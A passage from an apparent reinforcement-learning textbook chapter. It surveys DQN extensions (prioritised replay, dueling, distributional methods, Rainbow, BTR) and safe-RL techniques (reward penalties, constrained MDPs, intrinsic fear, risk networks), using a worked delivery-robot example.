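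Prioritised replay improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 games. But a large error does not always mean that there is something left to learn. Even when the network's estimate of the short route's value is exact, every fall still produces a large error and keeps a high priority. The program also updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, so one with a small early error may not be replayed again for a long time.

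### The dueling architecture

In many states the choice of action hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, for instance, steering left or right makes a difference only when another car is close. An ordinary DQN still has to learn a separate output for each action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dueling architecture, which splits the network after its early layers into two streams. One outputs a single value V(s) for the state, and the other outputs an advantage A(s, a) for each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the state's value. An update for one action changes V(s), which also changes the estimates for all the other actions.

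Simply adding the two outputs creates an identifiability problem, because many pairs of V and A give the same Q. At M, where hurrying is worth 9.5 and taking care 9.2, the network could output V = 9.5 with advantages of 0 and −0.3. It could equally output V = 0 with advantages of 9.5 and 9.2, in which case the state stream would have learned nothing. Wang and colleagues found that plain addition also performed poorly. They subtract the average advantage instead:

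Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions

Now V must equal the average of the action values, here 9.35, and the centred advantages are 0.15 and −0.15. Subtracting the largest advantage would make V the value of the best action, which is easier to interpret, but training was more stable with the average.

In a small test environment with known values, the dueling network learned about as fast as an ordinary one when there were 5 actions, and faster when actions that did nothing were added to make 10 or 20. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, pursue the same aim without a second stream. They add a layer with no weights of its own that shares value between the actions in a state. The layer improved DQN's overall performance across 57 games and greatly reduced overestimation.

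### Predicting the distribution of returns

An action value is an average, and very different prospects can have the same average. The short route, worth 9.0, pays 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. A route that always paid 9 would have the same value. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, train the network to predict the whole distribution of the return, written Z. It obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

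Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

The spread of Z describes randomness in the environment and in the agent's own actions, not uncertainty in the network's estimate. A network trained on only two examples of an action may predict a narrow distribution that is wrong.

The C51 algorithm represents the distribution of returns with 51 fixed values, called atoms, and the network outputs a probability for each atom under each action. In the usual Atari setting, the atoms run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. To compute a target, the program takes the distribution for the best action at the next state, multiplies its returns by γ and adds the reward. The resulting values rarely match the atoms exactly, so the program splits each probability between the two nearest atoms.

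For going long in the delivery example, the best action at M is to hurry, which gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05. Discounting reduces the 10 to 9.0, which is halfway between the atoms at 8.8 and 9.2, so each atom gets a probability of 0.475. This split keeps the average at 8.55. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the target ones.

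Quantile regression fixes the probabilities and lets the network learn the returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) gives the network N outputs per action, each of which estimates one quantile, the level below which a given share τ of the returns falls. Apart from some smoothing near zero, the loss is τ times the distance between target and output when the target is higher, and 1 − τ times the distance when it is lower. For τ = 0.05, a target below the output pushes it down nineteen times as hard as a target above pushes it up, so the two effects balance when 5% of targets lie below. On the short route, ten outputs for τ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would be one 0 and nine 10s, with a mean of 9.0. Unlike C51, this method does not require guessing the range of returns in advance. Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take τ as an input, so one network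 can estimate any quantile.

Both kinds of network normally choose the action with the highest mean, so on the delivery problem they would still send the robot by the short route. But they also allow other rules, such as judging each action by its worst 5% of outcomes. Some safe methods limit the tail of a cost distribution in this way.

The predicted distribution has weaker convergence guarantees than its mean. For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the right distribution. When the policy is greedy, only the mean is guaranteed to converge. Two actions may have almost the same mean even though one always returns 0 and the other returns about 1 or −1. A tiny error in the means can then switch the greedy action and completely change the distribution passed back to earlier states. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement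 Learning* (2019) noted that there were still few theoretical explanations for the gains in Atari scores.

### Rainbow

By 2017, several of these changes had improved DQN separately. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined Double DQN, prioritised replay, the dueling architecture, three-step targets and C51 with noisy networks. Noisy networks replace epsilon-greedy exploration by adding random noise to the weights, and the network learns how much noise to keep in different situations. The table gives each agent's median score over 57 games, where 100% is human expert level.

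| Agent | Median score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 79% |
| Double DQN | 117% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% |
| Double DQN with dueling architecture | 151% |
| DQN with C51 | 164% |
| Rainbow | 223% |

Rainbow reached DQN's final score after 7 million of the 200 million frames in a full run. A full run took about ten days on one GPU. When the evaluation started from positions in human games, which the agent had not reached in its own play, its median score fell to 153%, so part of its skill depended on familiar situations. Some of the comparison scores come from other papers, so small differences in the table mean little.

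Hessel and colleagues removed one part of the agent at a time to find out which parts mattered. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets hurt performance most, and the full agent beat each of these two reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing C51 had the next largest effect. It made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but then the reduced agent fell behind, mainly on games where it was already near or above human level. Noisy networks helped overall, with large gains in some games and small losses in others.

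Removing the dueling architecture or Double DQN from Rainbow made no significant difference to the median score. Double DQN had brought a large gain on its own, but an ablation measures only what a part adds to the others. Rainbow's highest atom was 10, while the actual returns were often higher, so the agent tended to underestimate them. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this limit counteracted the overestimation that Double DQN corrects, and that Double DQN would matter more if the atoms covered a wider range.

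### Value-based agents in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) took the same approach as Rainbow with six newer components. The paper appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2025. Its agent, BTR, uses a deeper network called Impala in place of DQN's three convolutional layers, and an implicit quantile network in place of C51. It also runs 64 copies of the game at once and makes one update on a batch of 256 for every 64 steps, so a full run has 781,000 updates, compared with 12.5 million for Rainbow.

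Another change to BTR's target, called Munchausen, adds to the reward a term that is close to zero if the network already favours the action taken and negative if it does not. This widens the gap between the best action and the second best, so a small estimation error is less likely to reverse their order. When Clark and colleagues removed the term, the average gap in the shooting game Phoenix fell from 0.28 to 0.06, and the score fell from 330,000 to 184,000. Munchausen also averages over the next actions instead of taking a maximum, which makes Double DQN unnecessary.

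On 60 Atari games, BTR had an interquartile mean of 7.4, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow. This measure is the average of the middle half of the scores, with 1 as the human level. BTR equalled or beat the human score on 52 games. A run of 200 million frames took under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow. These scores use the best evaluation during training for each game, a common practice that raises every agent's scores. BTR's scores are based on four runs.

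The new network, Impala, had the largest effect, raising the interquartile mean by 142% in an ablation on five games. Rainbow with Impala scored 6.3 on these games and BTR scored 7.7, so much of the progress since 2017 seems to come from a better image-processing network rather than a better learning rule. BTR also completed hard levels in three modern 3D games, including the final level of *Super Mario Galaxy*, while Rainbow stopped improving before it finished any of them.

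Two agents that use more compute than BTR scored higher on Atari. MEME is a value-based agent with a memory of earlier frames, and Dreamer-v3 learns a model of the game and trains on play simulated by that model.

| | BTR | MEME | Dreamer-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean, 60 games | 7.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Training time in days on an A100 GPU | 0.9 | not reported | 7.7 |
| Number of weights | 2.9 million | about 20 million or more | 200 million |
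| Updates | 781,000 | 3.75 million | 1.5 million |

BTR still struggles with games such as Montezuma's Revenge, which require a long sequence of correct actions before the first reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) addresses such games with Wayfarer, an agent that adds options to Rainbow's parts and an implicit quantile network. An option is a learned skill, such as crossing a room, that the agent can select like a single action. Wayfarer learns its options without using the game's rewards, by practising movement between areas of the game that are rarely connected in its experience. In Private Eye, one option led all the way to a gun that otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions to obtain.

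On ten games chosen for their difficulty, Wayfarer's median score was 69% of the human level after 200 million frames. It did better than Rainbow and IQN and about as well as Dreamer-v3, though the comparison did not include BTR. Removing options cut its median score at 100 million frames by more than half. No agent in the test scored above zero in Pitfall!, so exploration remains a problem for this family of agents nine years after Rainbow.

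### Where deep Q-networks are used

A DQN suits problems where the agent picks from a short list of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey on mobile networks, recommends value-based methods for choosing among scheduling or configuration options. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) applies dueling and distributional networks to trading, and Bista works through an example with drones that provide network coverage. These are research applications, so they show little about how many systems in daily operation contain a DQN.

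Continuous actions are harder for a deep Q-network because the agent must find the highest-valued action at every step. Even with only ten torque settings per joint, a network controlling a seven-joint robot arm would need ten million outputs, one for each combination. Researchers usually prefer policy-gradient methods for these problems. These methods train a network to output the action itself, or the probabilities of different actions, and adjust its weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. They can also learn a policy that is deliberately random. Many of them, including PPO, learn only from fresh experience, which is a drawback when each trial is slow or dangerous.

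Some methods for continuous actions, such as TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, train a policy network together with two Q-networks and a replay buffer. They use the lower of the two value estimates in the target to counter overestimation. Policy-gradient methods are common for fine-tuning language models, because a language model already outputs a probability for each possible next word and is therefore itself a policy. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts prioritised replay to that kind of training.

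## Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

The delivery robot falls on one trip in ten because a fall costs it nothing except the missed delivery. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty p from the reward at each fall and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. A fall then pays −p instead of 0, and the robot's three possible policies have these values at S:

- Short: 0.90 × 10 − 0.10p = 9 − 0.1p
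- Long, then hurry: 0.9 × (9.5 − 0.05p) = 8.55 − 0.045p
- Long, then care: 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28

| Penalty p | Short | Long, hurry | Long, care | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 8.55 | 8.28 | short |
| 5 | 8.50 | 8.33 | 8.28 | short |
| 7 | 8.30 | 8.24 | 8.28 | short |
| 8 | 8.20 | 8.19 | 8.28 | long, care |
| 10 | 8.00 | 8.10 | 8.28 | long, care |

The robot takes the short route when the penalty p is below 7.2 and takes the long route carefully when p is above 7.2, so its risk of falling drops from 10% to 0 at that point. No value of p makes it hurry along the long route, because hurrying is better than taking care only if p is below 6, and better than the short route only if p is above about 8.2.

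Now suppose that the robot's owner accepts a risk of 5% per trip. That rules out the short route. Of the two remaining policies, hurrying earns more (8.55 against 8.28), so it is the best deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. The owner cannot obtain it with any value of p. (A robot that sometimes chose its route at random could do slightly better still, as a later section explains.)

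A penalty subtracts a fixed amount of return for each unit of risk. On a graph of return against risk, taking care has a return of 8.28 at 0% risk, and the short route has a return of 9.0 at 10%. The straight line between them passes through 8.64 at 5% risk, above hurrying, which has a return of 8.55. So whatever the size of the penalty, either taking care or the short route scores higher than hurrying. Discounting slightly reduces the penalty for a fall at M, but not by enough to change this.

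Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same jump in a problem with a continuous choice. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x no higher than 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x has its worst value. Checking whether a problem has this shape requires knowing the trade-off near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

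A task can also require several things at once. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. Suppose that each step at the base earns 1 and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every second step, so it spends only half its time in the two regions instead of the required two thirds. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent enters that region and stays there. The right policy earns the most possible reward only when both weights are exactly 1, but then every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the right one.

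### Choosing and changing the penalty

Even when a suitable penalty exists, the designer has to find it, and its size depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards for deliveries were 100 and 92 instead of 10 and 9.2, the robot would change its behaviour at a penalty of 72. The reward clipping in the 2015 DQN would turn every penalty above 1 into a reward of −1.

The right penalty also depends on the transition probabilities, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, and the agent normally doesn't know them. With a penalty of 5, the robot takes the short route and falls on 10% of its trips. On a wetter floor, where the short route leads to a fall 12% of the time, the same penalty makes the robot take the long route and hurry, so it falls less often, on 5% of its trips.

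In practice, people look for the penalty by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network that had to have at least half of its weights equal to zero. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven training runs, while a method that worked with the limit directly took one.

A penalty also combines reward and risk in one number. With a penalty of 5, a perfectly trained network outputs 8.5 for the short route. It would output the same for a route that always delivered a parcel worth 8.5, so nobody can read the risk from the output. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, made this objection to giving error states large negative rewards. An optimal policy will generally avoid such states, but the designer doesn't learn how likely the agent is to enter one.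 They also thought some harms should not be included in the reward. For example, if a chemical plant's return is its yield, a fatal explosion should not be counted as a loss of yield.

Without a stated limit, a requirement is also easy to weaken. Ramirez and colleagues warn that lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. In the delivery example, lowering it from 8 to 7 raises the risk from 0 to 10%. Raising a stated limit from 5% to 8% would be a visible decision to allow more risk.

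Finally, changing the penalty makes the old estimates wrong. If the designer raises it from 5 to 10, the correct value of the short route falls from 8.5 to 8.0, and that of hurrying at M falls from 9.25 to 9.0. In a longer task, bootstrapping has to carry such changes back through every earlier state. The transitions in the replay buffer also still contain the old penalty, unless the program recorded falls separately and can recompute the rewards. A program with separate records of falls already has the data to train a second network.

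### Constrained Markov decision processes

The alternative is to leave the reward alone, count failures separately and set a limit on them. The usual formal model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman. It adds three things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost signal c, a discount factor for costs γ_c, and a limit d. For the robot, c is 1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

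maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over episodes and t counts the steps. In the delivery example with d = 0.05 and no discounting of costs, the best deterministic solution is to go long and hurry. The limit is in falls per trip, so it stays the same if deliveries start to pay ten times as much.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) treats a limit on risk as a different criterion from a weighted sum of return and risk. The criteria define different goals, but an algorithm may still use a weight to meet a limit. Geibel and Wysotzki, for example, state their problem as a limit on risk but solve it by adjusting a weight until the policy meets that limit. The survey lists their method among the weighted sums.

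A limit can apply to several quantities, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven versions. The version above, which limits the expected cost of an episode, is one of the most popular, partly because costs add up over time as rewards do, so the same learning methods work for both.

Another version limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. For the robot, this is the same as limiting the expected number of falls, because a fall ends the trip. The two limits differ when an episode continues after a failure. Suppose a car scrapes the kerb on one trip in a hundred, and scrapes it 20 times on that trip. The probability of failure is 1% and the expected number of scrapes per trip is 0.2, so a limit of 0.05 on the probability allows this driving, but the same limit on the expected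 number forbids it.

A limit on the probability of failure is hard to handle because the program has to track whether a failure has already happened. The expected number of visits to unsafe states is easier to work with and is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit. A policy that keeps the expected number below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability below 5%, though this may exclude some acceptable policies. The guarantee requires undiscounted costs. With γ_c = 0.99, a failure after 200 steps counts as only 0.13, so an agent could meet the limit by failing late.

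Both versions average over whole episodes, which can hide a dangerous situation that the agent rarely reaches. If a robot reaches a staircase on one trip in ten and falls there 20% of the time, its risk per trip is only 2%. Geibel and Wysotzki want the limit to hold from whatever state the agent starts in, and a 5% limit of that kind would forbid the robot's behaviour on the stairs.

The strictest versions require the cost to stay within a limit at every step, with certainty. Wachi and colleagues name planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications, because the agent must be safe there even while it is learning. The limit may vary over time, as a speed limit does along a road. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0 at every step, the delivery robot must take the long route and move carefully. If every action carried some risk, no policy could meet this limit.

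### Intrinsic fear

A DQN can also forget a penalty. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, it stops falling, and its past falls gradually drop out of the replay buffer. After that, no training example keeps the values of the dangerous actions low, and updates for other states can push them up until the agent walks over the cliff again.

Lipton, Kumar and colleagues named this cycle after Sisyphus in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They proposed a second network, called a fear model, that predicts from a state whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps (the fear radius). The programmer has to supply a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, but does not need to know which states lead to one.

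When a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the last few states before it, as many as the fear radius, in a list of dangerous states. It stores earlier states of the episode in a list of safe ones. The fear model trains on batches that contain equal numbers from both lists, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. Its output F(s) lies between 0 and 1, and the program subtracts it from the DQN's training target:

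y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − λF(s′)

or y = r − λ if the episode ends in a catastrophe. (The paper prints the first formula without γ, although its description of ordinary Q-learning includes it.) The fear factor λ sets how strongly fear counts, and the program raises it gradually from 0 at the start of training.

Dangerous states make up half of every batch, however rare they are in the agent's experience, so the fear model doesn't forget them as easily as the DQN does. This balancing also means that the model's output is not a true probability. If only one state in a hundred is dangerous, a model trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states will overestimate the danger in ambiguous ones. The overestimate matters little in a penalty, because the penalty's weight can be adjusted, but it would matter if the estimated risk had to stay below a limit of 5%.

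Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the forgetting in a game they created called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by 0.01 plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so higher positions earn more reward, but a player who goes beyond 1 falls off. The solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but with further training it kept switching between that policy and one that always moved right, and its rate of falls settled at a constant level. With a fear radius of 5 steps and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

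In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. A DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. In early tests with a short fear radius, some agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others did badly. The unsuccessful agents' fear models gave a strong warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20 steps. Training the DQN more often on its stored failures did not help, and an on-policy variant had the same problem as the DQN.

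They also tested the method on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with a fear model scored higher in all three. In Seaquest, however, these agents lost lives about as often as the DQN. They lost fewer at first but later gave up more lives for a higher score, so the fear model improved learning in that game without making the agent safer. In Freeway, the DQN never scored a point in the time allowed, so it was a weak baseline. All the networks were much simpler than the 2015 DQN, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and a larger network might forget more slowly.

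Lipton and colleagues prove that a perfect fear model leaves the optimal policy unchanged if that policy never comes near a catastrophe. The delivery robot doesn't meet this condition, since it falls on one trip in ten under the policy with the highest return. The method suits catastrophes that a competent agent would always avoid, but it doesn't settle how much risk to accept when taking risks increases reward.

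The fear model also scores states rather than actions. If the robot has often hurried and fallen at M, F(M) is high, and the penalty discourages the long route even if the robot would now take care there. A risk network with a separate output for each action can assign different risks to hurrying and taking care.

### When a penalty is enough

A penalty requires no second network and no change to the algorithm, and each training step takes about as much computation as before. Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties for strict requirements, but accept them for preferences and for problems where the trade-off curve has no dents like the one that hides the hurrying policy. In the wetter floor example above, any penalty between about 3.3 and 6 produces exactly the same policy as a 5% limit.

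A large penalty also works if failure is completely avoidable and the designer wants none at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large it must be when actions have predictable results. Suppose that an agent in an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step, and that an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. At best, the agent earns the highest reward r_max for H steps and −C from then on. An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest reward r_min at every step. Staying safe is always better if

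C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.11. With H = 100, it must exceed about 1.7, because the punishment comes later and discounting shrinks it more.

*ROSARL* (2023) describes a method that learns the size of the penalty from the agent's value estimates, so nobody has to tune it. The paper reports safer policies than those from popular methods with constraints. But the penalty is meant to minimize the probability of reaching unsafe states, so the delivery robot would try to reduce its risk as far as possible even if its owner were content with 5%.

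### Adding the cost so far to the state

When an agent can fail more than once in an episode, a penalty can be more precise if the agent knows how much cost it has accumulated. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds the accumulated cost to the state. A robot that has crossed one pit is then in a different state from a robot at the same square that has crossed none, so it can behave differently.

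The reward stays unchanged as long as the total cost is within the limit, whereas an ordinary penalty lowers it for every unit of cost. On the step that takes the total over the limit, the program subtracts λ times the whole cost so far, and after that it subtracts λ times each further cost. It divides each penalty by γᵗ so that discounting does not shrink the penalties for late violations.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between three paths. Two of them give a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third gives a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4, and the agent must choose each path at least a tenth of the time. With an ordinary penalty, the third path is best once 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. If only paths over the limit are penalized, the third path is best once 3 exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 1. Both methods then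 produce the same policy, but the second needs a smaller penalty, which according to Jiang and colleagues can help the agent reach safe behaviour sooner.

They also prove that a large enough λ always yields a policy whose expected cost is within the limit, though it may not be the best such policy. For the delivery robot with a limit of 0.05, their formula guarantees a policy within the limit when λ is at least (9 − 8.28)/0.05 = 14.4, and the resulting policy is to take care. Adding the cost to the state doesn't remove the jump in this example, because the cost so far stays 0 until a fall ends the trip. The method can only help when an agent continues after incurring a cost.

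Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to two existing algorithms. Safe DQN is a DQN with the augmented state and the new penalties. It picks the action with the highest value without checking whether it is safe. During training, the program multiplies λ by 0.95, down to a minimum, whenever all recent episodes have stayed within the limit, so that the agent does not become too cautious. Safe SAC, based on Soft Actor-Critic, adds two networks that estimate future cost. It chooses only among actions for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost stays within the limit, so its results do not measure the effect of penalties alone.

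The first test was a grid world with pits, with a limit of one pit per episode on average. Safe DQN and Safe SAC earned similar rewards and met the limit after 1,000 episodes. An ordinary DQN earned the most but exceeded the limit. Two earlier methods designed for constraints also exceeded it, one of them reaching more than twice the limit. In two simulated robot navigation tasks, Safe SAC earned the highest reward while meeting the limit. Constrained policy optimisation, an established method, earned about as much but exceeded the limit. Two other established methods met the limit but earned less.

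All these results are averages over five runs and describe costs after some training. In the grid world, the agents needed the first 1,000 episodes to become safe. The size of λ still mattered, although a wide range of values worked. In the grid world, Safe SAC performed well with λ at 1, 5 and 10, but with λ at 0.001 it behaved almost as if there were no penalty.

An agent of this kind must keep track of its costs even after training, because they are part of its state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses this requirement for accumulated rewards, and the same holds for costs. A simulator can count every contact with an obstacle, but a real robot may have no sensor that registers a light scrape. One solution is to learn a model that predicts the average cost of each transition and to add up its predictions. The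 agent then acts on an estimate of its past costs, and any error in the model accumulates over the episode.

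## What the risk network predicts

The risk network learns from a record of failures instead of the reward. A higher output, Q_C(s, a), means that an action is more dangerous. A designer who wants to compare this output with a limit such as 5% needs to know what the number represents.

Geibel and Wysotzki make it a probability. They mark certain states as error states, which the agent should avoid and which end the episode. An episode can also end harmlessly, for example with a delivery. The risk of a state s under a policy π is the probability that the agent ever enters an error state if it starts in s and follows π:

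ρπ(s) = P(some state on the path is an error state | start in s, follow π)

An error state has risk 1, and a harmless final state has risk 0. At S, the delivery robot's risk is 0.10 if it takes the short route, 0.05 if it takes the long route and hurries, and 0 if it takes the long route carefully.

The definition of risk doesn't include the reward, so an agent with low risk can still fail at its task. For example, a robot that never moves has a risk of 0 but makes no deliveries.

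The risk network may also need more information than the reward network. Geibel and Wysotzki discuss a tank in a chemical plant, where the reward depends only on the outflow that the controller chooses, but the danger of overflowing depends on how full the tank already is. A state that contains only the time therefore satisfies the Markov condition for the reward but not for the risk.

### Why a Q-network can learn this probability

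Q-learning estimates expected sums of future signals, while risk is the probability of a single event. Geibel and Wysotzki show that this probability equals the expected sum if the agent receives a signal of 1 exactly once when it fails, and 0 otherwise.

1. Add an extra final state that follows every ending. The step from an error state to this extra state costs 1, and every other step costs 0.
2. An episode contains at most one error state, because it ends there. The undiscounted sum of its costs, C = c₁ + c₂ + …, is therefore 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't.
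3. The expected value of C is 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0), which is P(C = 1), the probability of failure.

The extra state gives error states themselves a risk of 1. A program can instead record the cost on the step into an error state, which gives the same values in every state where the agent can still choose an action.

The proof also works when there are several dangerous places. Suppose a robot's route passes two staircases, and it has a 10% chance of falling at each one it reaches. Its risk is 19%, not 20%, because it reaches the second staircase on only 90% of its trips. The expected cost is also 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, since a robot that has already fallen can't incur the cost again.

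### The training target

The risk network can use the same training loop as a DQN, with a different target:

y_C = c + (1 − c) Q_C(s′, a′; θ⁻)

or y_C = 0 if the episode ended harmlessly. Here θ⁻ are the weights of the risk network's own target network. If the robot falls, the cost c is 1 and the target is 1. If it delivers the parcel, the target is 0. If it goes long and arrives at M, the target is the estimated risk of the next action a′ at M.

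On the short route, one target in ten is 1 and the others are 0, so the estimate should settle at 0.10. For the long route, the target depends on what the robot will do at M. If the target network's outputs at M are 0.06 for hurrying and 0.01 for taking care, the target is 0.06 or 0.01, depending on which action the program uses as a′.

The factor 1 − c matters when the episode continues after a failure, as with the car that scrapes the kerb 20 times on one trip in a hundred. With the factor, the target excludes scrapes after the first, so the network learns the probability of scraping the kerb at all, 0.01. Without it, the network learns the expected number of scrapes, 0.2.

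If the program stops an episode at a time limit, such as 1,000 steps, the target should still include the estimate for s′, because the robot has not reached a harmless end and might have fallen on the next step. A target of 0 would make every state near the time limit look safe.

### What discounting does to a risk

Most risk networks in practice use a discount factor γ_C below 1, which multiplies the estimate for the next state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and *MESA* (2021), a paper on adapting safely to changed conditions, both use a target of this kind:

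y_C = c + γ_C (1 − c) Q_C(s′, a′; θ⁻)

When γ_C is below 1, the output is lower than the true risk unless failure is immediate or impossible. With γ_C = 0.99, a certain failure 50 steps away has a value of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. An action that leads to immediate failure 60.5% of the time and is otherwise safe has the same value, so the same output can mean a likely failure now or a certain one later.

A discounted value is the probability of failure in an imaginary episode that has a 1% chance of stopping harmlessly after each step. The value 0.605 is the probability that the failure comes before such a stop. Such episodes would last 100 steps on average, so failures much later than that add little to the value.

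A limit on single actions can therefore miss distant failures, just as a discounted limit on whole episodes can. A limit of 0.05 allows an action even if a failure 299 steps later is certain. At ten decisions per second, that is a crash about 30 seconds away. The estimate rises as the crash approaches, but this helps only if the robot can still avoid the crash when the estimate exceeds the limit.

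Srinivasan and colleagues discount anyway, to limit how far back a failure affects earlier estimates. Discounting also removes errors that would otherwise persist. Suppose that the estimated risk of waiting is 0.3 and all other actions have higher estimates. The true risk is 0, because a robot that waits forever never falls. If the target uses the safest next action, the undiscounted target for waiting is 0.3 again, so the estimate never changes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first target is 0.297, and repeated updates bring the estimate down towards 0.

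Geibel and Wysotzki therefore need further conditions to guarantee convergence in the undiscounted case, for example that every policy eventually ends the episode. They also suggest a compromise in which the program learns from a discounted risk but keeps a second, undiscounted estimate to compare with the limit.

### A fixed horizon

Another way to leave out the distant future is to predict the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. If F_h(s, a) is the probability of failing within h steps, then F₀ = 0 and

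F_{h+1}(s, a) = E[ c + (1 − c) F_h(s′, a′) ]

The target for 50 steps uses the estimate for 49 steps, so the network needs the number of remaining steps as an input or a separate output for each horizon. But its outputs are undistorted probabilities, so a failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps has a value of 1 with a horizon of 50.

With a 50-step horizon, a failure that is certain to happen 51 steps from now has a value of 0. For a car that needs 60 steps to stop, the warning comes ten steps too late. The fear model in the previous section had this weakness in Cart-Pole, where five steps were not enough to save the pole. A fixed horizon excludes any failure beyond it, whereas discounting only reduces the failure's value, so the horizon has to be longer than the time the agent needs to get out of danger.

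In a task that never ends, undiscounted risk can be 1 in every state and for every action, which is correct but doesn't help the agent choose between actions. For example, a robot that fails with probability 0.1% at every step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is certain to fail eventually. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about earlier methods that estimate the probability of staying safe forever, and instead measures how quickly the probability of survival declines.

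Suppose a robot works on a floor that is either dry or wet. A dry floor stays dry with probability 90% and otherwise becomes wet. On a wet floor, the robot falls with probability 20%, and otherwise the floor dries. After enough steps, a robot that is still standing stays up through each further step with probability 98.15%, whichever floor it started on. A robot that starts on a wet floor is 0.815 times as likely to be standing after a long period as one that starts on a dry floor.

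The 98.15% applies to the policy as a whole, while the 0.815 is used to compare states. They come from the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the equation that carries survival probabilities from one step to the next. Jang and colleagues train a network to estimate both from experience. These estimates have a clearer meaning, but in simulated control tasks the agents were only about as good as modern alternatives in both reward and safety.

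### Which policy the estimate assumes

The choice of a′ in the target determines the continuation policy, and this is the most important decision in designing a risk network. The robot's choice at M changes both the value and the risk of the long route at S (here without discounting the risk):

| Behaviour at M | Value of going long | Risk of going long |
|---|---|---|
| Take care (least risky) | 8.28 | 0 |
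| Choose at random | 8.42 | 0.025 |
| Usually hurry, explore with ε = 0.1 | 8.54 | 0.0475 |
| Hurry (highest reward) | 8.55 | 0.05 |

The program takes the minimum of Q_C(s′, a′) over the next actions, which assumes that the agent will continue in the least risky way. The estimate therefore describes whether the agent can still avoid danger, rather than whether it will. It doesn't depend on the reward, so it stays valid when the robot gets a new task in the same surroundings.

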